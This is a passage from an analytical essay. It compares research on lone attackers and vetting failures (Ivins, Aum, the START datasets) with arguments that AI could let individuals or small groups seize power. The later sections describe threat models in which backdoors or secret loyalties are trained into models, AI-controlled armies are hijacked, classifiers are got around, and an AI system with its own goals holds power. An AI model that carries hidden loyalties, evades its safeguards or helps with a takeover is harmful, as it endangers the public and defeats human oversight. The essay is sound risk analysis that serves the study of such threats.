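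| Treating clinicians | Did not report significant information; many did not know he had a clearance |
| The institute | Failed in supervision, documentation and communication |

Ivins had signed several waivers, so privacy law did not prevent his clinicians from sharing information about him, although some may have believed that it did. The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008 recommended hospitalising him against his will because he might kill himself or others, but still held that Ivins should have full access to anthrax.

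The panel also concluded that Ivins had sent the letters. "Psychiatrists agree" (*The Bend Bulletin*, 2011) quotes the panel's view that he was "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings" and had the motivation and the means. *The Washington Times* (2011) gives his motives as revenge and a desire for personal and career validation.

Annette Hanson, a forensic psychiatrist, criticised this conclusion in The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*. She argued that the panel had inferred guilt partly from psychology, although most American courts do not admit psychological profiles as evidence of guilt. She also saw an appearance of bias, because the organisation that convened the panel had worked with the FBI. ABC News (2011) reports that the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI during the investigation.

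The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) states that the panel did not try to derive a profile of a bioterrorist and that none of its members believes one exists. This answers the general charge of profiling, but not Hanson's main objection. Almost nobody with Ivins's history would post anthrax, so his history adds little to the case unless other evidence already points to him. The panel's account of his last months is even weaker evidence about 2001. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, quotes the panel's view that only psychiatric commitment prevented him from carrying out a mass shooting. But he was under investigation for murder by then, and the strain could have changed his behaviour.

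The findings on vetting are much more secure because they don't depend on whether Ivins sent the letters. The Army gave him access to anthrax without learning facts that the panel judged should have disqualified him. It could have learned them by reading records he had agreed to release.

### How an access filter fails

Hiring and vetting depend heavily on what applicants disclose and on whether anyone checks it. Ivins's employer did not know his psychiatric history, many of his clinicians knew the history but not that he held a clearance, and no one combined this information. Years of uneventful work can also make colleagues less watchful. The panel found that many of Ivins's colleagues noticed his deterioration in his final months at the institute and did not report it.

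Unlike Asahara, someone in Ivins's position would not have had to tell anyone what he intended. A colleague might have noticed his distress or odd behaviour, but he would have given no orders that anyone could refuse, so only the access filter could have stopped him.

The panel recommended that staff agree to release their complete medical records as a condition of access, and that clinicians with no connection to the employee assess that person's fitness for the work. According to the Associated Press, the panel also wanted background investigators trained to recognise warning signs. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* now advises American laboratories on how to assess people with access to dangerous pathogens.

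Stricter vetting can leave employers knowing less about their scientists, though. If scientists expect to lose their jobs over a diagnosis, some will avoid treatment or conceal it. Almost all scientists with a diagnosis would be safe to employ. Break-ins and threats of violence are better grounds for removing someone's access than a diagnosis, because they are rarer and more closely related to the danger.

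Groups can sometimes get around screening for access by recruiting people who have already passed it. Aum did something similar with skills by recruiting scientists whom universities had already trained. Universities assess students' ability but cannot know what a leader might later ask them to do. Someone acting alone must have both the skills and the access himself.

### Lone and group attempts since 1990

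Aum shows that needing collaborators does not always keep out extreme aims. Ivins's employment record shows that vetting can miss what it is supposed to find, even if he was innocent of the attacks. But neither case shows how often these filters work, because scientists who refuse to help a violent group and troubled applicants who never get the job rarely leave records that researchers could count.

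Two databases of known cases give some idea of who attempts such attacks. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiled both, and Binder (2025) describes them in *Foundational Datasets*. One covers 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state actors pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, mostly for ideological reasons. The other covers 541 identified people since 1932 and includes ordinary criminals. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

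| | Individuals | Small independent cells | Formal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 593 events | 14.2% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Identified people | 184 | 97 | 260 |
| With a criminal motive | 136 | 36 | 6 |
| With an unknown motive | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| With a known ideology | 27 | 55 | 254 |

In the remaining 13.7% of events, the type of perpetrator is unknown. Formal groups account for most of the rest, and only 27 of the 336 people with a known ideology (8%) acted as individuals. Most of the individuals were criminals with no political cause. All twelve individuals who killed at least five people each had criminal motives. Only one of the twelve was known to have an advanced education, so laboratory vetting would probably have been irrelevant to most of them.

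The share for formal groups does not show that small conspiracies are more dangerous than individuals. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks took place during an active insurgency, where groups often have far more people and resources than a terrorist cell. A single group can also account for many events, as one in China did in 1998, with 22. And an individual who considers such an attack and gives up may never be noticed, whereas several people know about a group's abandoned plan.

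That last problem also affects an earlier comparison. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* covers 458 cases from 1990 to 2011, of which about 64 (14%) involved individuals or unaffiliated cells. About 51% of those cases ended in an attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations. With only 64 cases, chance could explain the difference. Missing records of abandoned plans would also make individuals look more likely to go through with an attack than they are.

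In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) used similar data and found that individuals and small cells had attempted cruder, smaller and less frequent attacks than formal organisations. Their motives were also narrower and more personal, and they generally limited their ambitions to what they could do. An individual may therefore be less likely than a group to attempt mass killing, even without a recruitment filter, because he has fewer resources.

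Binder reports that sophisticated attempts to obtain or use biological weapons are extremely rare and have been limited to criminals with inside access. That fits the FBI's account of Ivins, whose alleged motives were largely personal even though some of the letters went to politicians. If his motives were largely personal, he may not count as a lone actor, since a lone actor's attack has to be political. The databases rely entirely on public sources, which often leave out a perpetrator's training and work history, so insiders may be more common among the known cases than the records show.

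## What lone attackers can show about seizing power with AI

Asahara needed scientists to make his weapons and followers to use them. Someone taking over a country would need far more help, from soldiers, police, officials and many others. Some writers on AI think this need protects everyone else, because people report the worst leaders or refuse to help them. They think AI could remove that protection. Lone attackers look like useful evidence here, since they show who attempts political violence when nobody else has to agree.

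The inference has four steps:

1. Seizing power has required many collaborators.
2. Collaborators refuse to help some would-be leaders, or expose them.
3. AI systems could do the collaborators' work.
4. People whom collaborators would have stopped could therefore succeed.

### Who argues each step

Much of this case comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which Davidson discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who stage a conventional coup need part of the armed forces to join in and most of the rest to stand aside. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this constraint in three ways. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone running an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into a system that others later put in charge of weapons.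 Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Davidson and colleagues' most extreme scenario, in which millions of AI systems, each more capable than any human, help a single person seize power.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own most advanced systems, draws the same contrast between a traditional coup with many conspirators and an AI-enabled one that a small group could organise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that automated armies could make coups more likely, and that almost all power in the world could end up with one country, one company or even one person.

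In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out orders, and that those people often have limits on how inhumane they will be. An autocracy that relied on AI would not face those limits.

Collaborators have stopped some leaders but not others. Taguchi Shūji turned against Asahara, but other members of Aum killed him before he could expose anything. Hitler, Stalin and Mao found all the collaborators they needed. Nobody knows what proportion of leaders collaborators have stopped, or whether those leaders were the most dangerous.

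The last step needs a claim about what kind of person would benefit. Althaus and Baumann (2020) come closest to making one in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They fear that a malevolent individual or small group could use advanced AI to take permanent control of the world, leaving nobody to check a dictator's sadism. But they worry mainly because malevolent people have so often come to power without AI, and their argument does not rely on AI replacing collaborators.

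Davidson and colleagues base their arguments on coups, and Althaus and Baumann base theirs on dictators. Amodei writes about lone attackers, but he uses them to argue that AI could help people cause mass destruction and explicitly treats seizing power as a different problem.

### Ability and motive

Mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and Amodei thinks the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to start a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei regards Kaczynski and Ivins as rare exceptions. He worries that AI could give the loner the expert's ability, and that if enough people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might already be doubling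 or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas, though that chance could still be small.

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that ability and motive rarely go together. Amodei replies that a difficult task selects for ability. Suppose that one in 10,000 non-experts wants to commit mass murder, but only one in 20,000 experts does. A country with a million non-experts and 20,000 experts would then have 100 non-experts and one expert with the motive. As long as the attack requires expertise, only that expert could carry it out. If AI removed that requirement, 100 of the 101 possible attackers would be non-experts. The reply is sound, and it also suggests that the psychology of past attackers may be a poor guide to that of future ones.

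Amodei's description of lone attackers is less accurate. He writes, in a passage highlighted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that most individual bad actors are disturbed, so their behavior is almost by definition unpredictable and irrational. Only a minority of the lone actors in Corner and Gill's studies had even a suspected disorder, and those who did planned at least as carefully as the rest. The British figure was higher, but it also counted conditions such as autism, which do not make people irrational.

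Amodei also mistakenly calls Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University, the leader of Aum. The leader was Asahara, who had the motive but no scientific training, and who recruited Endo for his ability. Correcting the mistake strengthens Amodei's argument, because if an AI system could have done Endo's work, Asahara would not have needed to convert a virologist. The argument about seizing power depends on the same substitution of AI for a collaborator.

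Amodei expects small actors to be the main danger when AI is used for destruction, and large actors to be the main danger when it is used to seize power. He explains that a person with little power can cause great destruction if an attack is much harder to defend against than to carry out. Seizing power, however, requires enough strength to overcome everyone else. If AI makes every user stronger, a lone user still does not catch up with a government that has more and better AI.

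### Two attackers who consulted a chatbot

Amodei writes that attackers have already used language models, though not for biological attacks. He names no cases, but two from 2025 are well documented.

Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a vehicle that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the explosion. He left notes calling the explosion a wake-up call for the country and denying that it was terrorism. The FBI thought he probably had post-traumatic stress disorder and described the case as a suicide.

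In May 2025, Guy Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. He objected to people being brought into existence without their consent. According to a federal criminal complaint, he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. The complaint also accused another man of supplying him with materials, but that man died in custody before trial.

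Neither case is a good example of what Amodei fears. Livelsberger had years of elite military training, so he was not an unskilled loner who depended on AI for his ability. Bartkus allegedly had a human supplier and may not count as a lone actor. Neither man killed anyone else or was trying to take power.

Two cases also can't show a trend. Chatbots are now ordinary tools. If a third of adults consult one, about a third of attackers will have done so even if it made no difference to any of them. Investigators now look for chat records, so they will find more cases each year whether or not AI is becoming more important to attackers. To learn whether it matters, researchers would have to compare how far attackers got with AI and how far similar attackers got without it.

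The small number of cases is not very reassuring either. Amodei points out that murderers tend to copy each other. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change. Westman and the San Diego attackers imitated the Christchurch killer. If one attacker used AI with spectacular results, others might follow, and earlier cases would have given little warning.

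### What happens when the recruitment filter goes

The inference depends on how recruitment changes the mix of people who get to act. Suppose, for example, that 100 people want to take part in political violence, and 20 of them have a trait that groups dislike. Groups accept 10% of those with the trait and 50% of the rest.

| | With the trait | Without it | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
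| Everyone who would like to act | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| People whom groups accept | 2 | 40 | 4.8% |
| People whom groups turn away | 18 | 40 | 31% |

If everyone whom groups turned away went on to attack alone, a comparison of lone and group actors would give an odds ratio of 9, slightly above the 8.2 that Gruenewald and colleagues found in their study of American far-right killers. In this model, the trait does not affect anyone's willingness to attack, so screening by itself could produce a gap as large as the one researchers have observed. But the acceptance rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

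Now suppose that AI makes recruitment unnecessary. All 100 people who would like to act can then do so, and 20% of them have the trait. The share therefore rises from 4.8% to 20%, which is still below the 31% found among today's lone attackers. Today's lone attackers are a poor guide to that future because they are partly the people left over after groups have recruited those they want. If recruitment stopped mattering, the people groups now recruit would act alone too.

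The 31% does describe the newcomers. If the 42 people whom groups would have accepted carried on as before, AI would have enabled only the other 58 to act. But an assessment of the overall danger has to count all 100 people.

The number of people with the trait who can act matters more than their share of everyone who can act. In the model, that number rises from two to 20, while the total rises only from 42 to 100. The tenfold increase follows directly from the 10% acceptance rate and would be the same however common the trait was. If the trait is rare, though, the number stays small even after the increase. For example, if only 5% of the people with access to powerful AI have the trait, the number able to act would rise from 0.5 to 5 for every 100 people with access, and their share of those able to act would rise from 1% to 5%.

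The result changes if collaborators like the trait. Suppose the trait is ruthlessness, and 20 of 100 would-be leaders have it. If collaborators follow half of the ruthless leaders but only a quarter of the others, ten of the 30 leaders who find support are ruthless, or 33%. If AI made support unnecessary, that share would fall to 20%, but the number of ruthless people able to try to seize power would double from ten to 20.

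### How many collaborators AI would have to replace

AI can weaken the filter even if it replaces only some collaborators. Suppose each recruit has a 10% chance of exposing the plot if the leader is dangerous, and a 2% chance otherwise. The plot fails if anyone exposes it. The last column assumes, as before, that 20% of would-be leaders are dangerous.

| Collaborators needed | Dangerous leaders who get through | Other leaders who get through | Share of successful leaders who are dangerous |
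|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 16% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Needing other people's help makes it harder for a leader to seize power, but most of that protection is gone once the leader needs only three people. The concern therefore includes small groups of close friends, who could be almost as hard to stop as one person acting alone.

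The calculation assumes that each collaborator decides independently, which makes the filter look stronger than it is. Conspirators recruit people who already agree with them, and Aum's members stayed silent partly because they had taken part in earlier crimes or feared punishment. If 20 collaborators think alike, they may provide no more protection than one.

### Screening applicants and refusing a leader

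The research on lone attackers is about how organisations choose members, whereas the argument about AI is about whether members choose to follow a leader. Evidence about one decision is of little use for understanding the other. A general who plans a coup is not seeking admission to a group, and neither was Asahara, who founded his own movement.

Armed groups like those Merari studied mostly screen for reliability and loyalty. An organisation that does this well will have fewer members who would go to the police or refuse to take part in an atrocity. Strict screening could therefore produce psychologically stable members while leaving a murderous leader freer to do what he wants.

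The screening evidence does not suggest that groups reject people for having aims that are too extreme. If AI replaced an organisation like al-Qaeda, no useful safeguard would be lost, because its recruiters were not protecting the public. The safeguard worth keeping is the soldiers, civil servants and engineers who would refuse an illegal order. Studies of mutinies, failed coups and whistleblowers would be much better evidence of how well this safeguard works than studies of terrorists.

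### Disorder and malevolence

Researchers have also measured the wrong trait in lone attackers. Their data are about mental disorder, whereas Althaus and Baumann are concerned with malevolence, which they define by four overlapping traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends). Everyone has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann mean only people in whom at least some are very strong.

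Someone with schizophrenia or depression need not have any malevolent traits. Althaus and Baumann likewise note that autistic people may have less of certain kinds of empathy but are not more malevolent than anyone else. Antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders do overlap with malevolence, but most studies of lone attackers count all disorders together, so they can't show how common these two are.

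Clinical records would miss the people whom Althaus and Baumann fear most. A malevolent person who controls his impulses has no reason to see a therapist and usually avoids a criminal conviction. He may be charming and know how to appear selfless. Research on psychopathy also underrepresents such people because it relies heavily on prisoners. A psychiatric check on people with access to powerful AI would therefore exclude many harmless people who have a diagnosis while missing the most dangerous people.

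Such a person would also be good at recruiting. Churchill and Truman both thought at some point that they could trust Stalin, although Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that politicians may say such things to keep an alliance together. If malevolent people are skilled at winning followers, needing followers does little to stop them, so it matters less if AI removes that need. People whose disorder makes others wary would gain more from AI, but there is little reason to think they would be worse rulers than anyone else who took power by force.

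The evidence about dictators also has problems. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are famous for the harm they did, and Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for malevolent traits in such leaders than in those who did more good. They consider the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider risks, such as war and extremism, fairly weak. They also accept that political instability and extremist ideologies may have mattered more than any leader's personality. Still, dictators are much more relevant to seizing power with AI than lone attackers are, because they did seize and hold power.

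### Access to the systems

Almost anyone can get a knife or a car, but very few people could command enough AI to overpower a government. Amodei ranks the actors he worries about in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. His list does not include individuals with no position in a government or a company.

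The people inside these institutions have already passed through hiring, promotion, security vetting or elections. These filters probably lower the rate of severe mental disorder among them but may raise the rate of malevolence. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that malevolent traits could be more common among business, military and political leaders than in the general population, because people with those traits want power more and may be better at getting it. They suggest that choosing leaders at random might be safer than fierce competition that favours the ruthless, since malevolent people would then be no more common among leaders than in the population.

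*AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that insiders or third parties could copy an AI system out of a company and use it for a coup. But a thief would lack the data centres needed to run the system at scale, and would have no army or official position. The company and the government would still have their own copies. Theft could make an individual much more destructive without bringing him close to ruling a country.

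Taking control of a system that is already in command is a more serious possibility. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls an extremely capable system subverts existing political and military authority, perhaps through a backdoor inserted by an engineer or hacker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a cyberattack on an AI-controlled army could give the attacker its weapons, whereas a conventional attack would destroy some of them. One engineer might then be able to seize power without a data centre, followers or high office.

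Of the attackers in the research, this engineer most resembles Ivins as the FBI described him. An employer would have vetted the engineer, and he would not need anyone's agreement to act. The comparison supports the concern that vetting can fail badly, but it rests on one disputed case. Also, someone who mails anthrax for personal reasons may not want to govern.

Another reply is that powerful models may spread until everyone has them. That would help a lone attacker destroy something, but it would help him much less in taking power, because his opponents would have the same models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread access is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. That explanation is missing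 for an outsider with a widely available model. It is easier to give for an insider with a backdoor into a country's weapons, though it assumes that the country has already handed its weapons over to AI.

### Taking power and keeping it

Most lone attacks are over within minutes or hours, but someone who seizes a government has to spend years stopping others from taking it back. That requires controlling the armed forces, money and the flow of information, and responding to opponents who keep changing their methods.

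Amodei thinks a version of this is the best objection to his argument about biological weapons. The objection is that even with an AI's help, an attack that took months would demand more patience than most disturbed people have. He answers that this is weak protection, because motives can change and some ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, are very patient. Corner and Gill's results on planning support his answer, as does the case of Kaczynski, who evaded capture for nearly 20 years.

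The objection is stronger when the aim is to rule. Planning one attack, or several, is a limited task with an end. Kaczynski managed his campaign by living alone and dealing with almost nobody, but running a state requires dealing with many people. None of the research on lone attackers measured anything like the ability to hold power, so it gives no reason to think people like them could do it.

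AI might do the managing instead. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a country, a group or an individual on diplomacy and military strategy. A ruler who could not manage a ministry might be able to direct an AI that managed all of them. But he would have to trust it completely, because he would have no human staff able to check its work. If the system had goals of its own, he would have put it in power instead of himself. The danger would then come from the system, and his personality would matter much less.

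Someone who controlled an automated army for only a week could still kill a great many people, even with no idea how to govern. This makes a short-lived takeover more like mass destruction, for which the comparison with lone attackers is stronger.

### If one case is enough

Amodei argues that even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". He was writing about biological weapons, but the same could be true of a permanent dictatorship. If so, it would not matter that most people with access to AI would never attempt a takeover.

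Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people have enough access to seize power with AI, and 50 of them are malevolent. If each of the 50 has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds within 20 years is about 9.5%. If needing collaborators stopped nine in ten of their attempts, the chance would fall to about 1%.

The 9.5% depends almost entirely on the one in 10,000 figure, which is a guess. At one in a million, it falls to 0.1%. Data on lone attackers can't improve the guess, because none of them had the opportunity to seize power with AI. So the argument shows that a rare motive can matter, but not that this one is common enough.

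Suppose the other 950 people are each only a tenth as likely to take over, at one in 100,000 a year. Because there are so many more of them, their combined chance over 20 years is about 17%, well above the 9.5% for the malevolent group. Ordinary officials who are convinced that the country faces ruin may therefore be a greater part of the problem than sadists. The same effect of group size makes a diagnosis useless for finding terrorists. Safeguards that depend on identifying malevolent people would miss most of the risk in this example.

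### What could replace the filter

An AI system could in principle refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might. Anthropic gives its models a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with weapons of mass destruction. Amodei concedes that people can get around any model's training. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has therefore also run classifiers, separate systems that detect and block outputs related to biological weapons. He reports that they have generally withstood even sophisticated attempts to defeat them, and that they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Only some competitors have similar systems, and no rule prevents a company from removing them to save money.

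This is encouraging evidence about outsiders, though it comes from the company that makes the classifiers and concerns a narrow technical subject. Requests for help with a coup are harder to recognise, because asking for a speech, a budget or a plan to move troops can be innocent. The more serious weakness is that refusals mainly restrict ordinary users. Whoever controls a model's training can remove the refusals or train in a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, whereas a general can't quickly retrain his officers.

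AI collaborators are also less independent of each other than human ones. If a dangerous leader gives the same order to 20 copies of one model, they will probably all comply or all refuse, so in the earlier table they count as roughly one collaborator, not 20. A government could recover some independence by using systems from several companies, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for critical systems. This would help only if the companies trained their models separately and no single person could give orders to all of them.

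Monitoring could make up for some of this. Amodei recommends that companies watch how people use their models, publish the problems they find, and examine the models' inner workings for goals that their behaviour doesn't reveal. He also supports the transparency laws that California and New York have passed for large AI developers. But if the person planning to misuse the system runs the company, he also controls the people who do the monitoring. Amodei accepts that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for AI companies. He suggests, among other things, that they publicly commit not to let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

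Employers might also try to screen the people who have access. Althaus and Baumann would like a test for malevolence that nobody can cheat, which employers could use much as they use security clearances. No such test exists, and even a good one would make many mistakes. If it correctly classified 90% of people, it would identify 45 of the 50 malevolent people in the example above but also flag 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of the people it flagged would not be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann also warn that governments could use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

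Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to share in overseeing them. Requiring several people from different institutions to approve certain orders would restore the need for collaborators. Nobody would have to judge character, because the rule would apply equally to a sadist, a fanatic and a well-meaning official who had decided to set the constitution aside for a time.

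There is no record yet of how well such arrangements work with powerful AI. A familiar weakness is that a leader who can dismiss the people whose approval he needs, or choose their replacements, will end up with approvers who agree with him. In the model of the collaborators, requiring approval from three people instead of one reduces a dangerous leader's chance of getting through from 90% to 73%, but only if all three are free to refuse.
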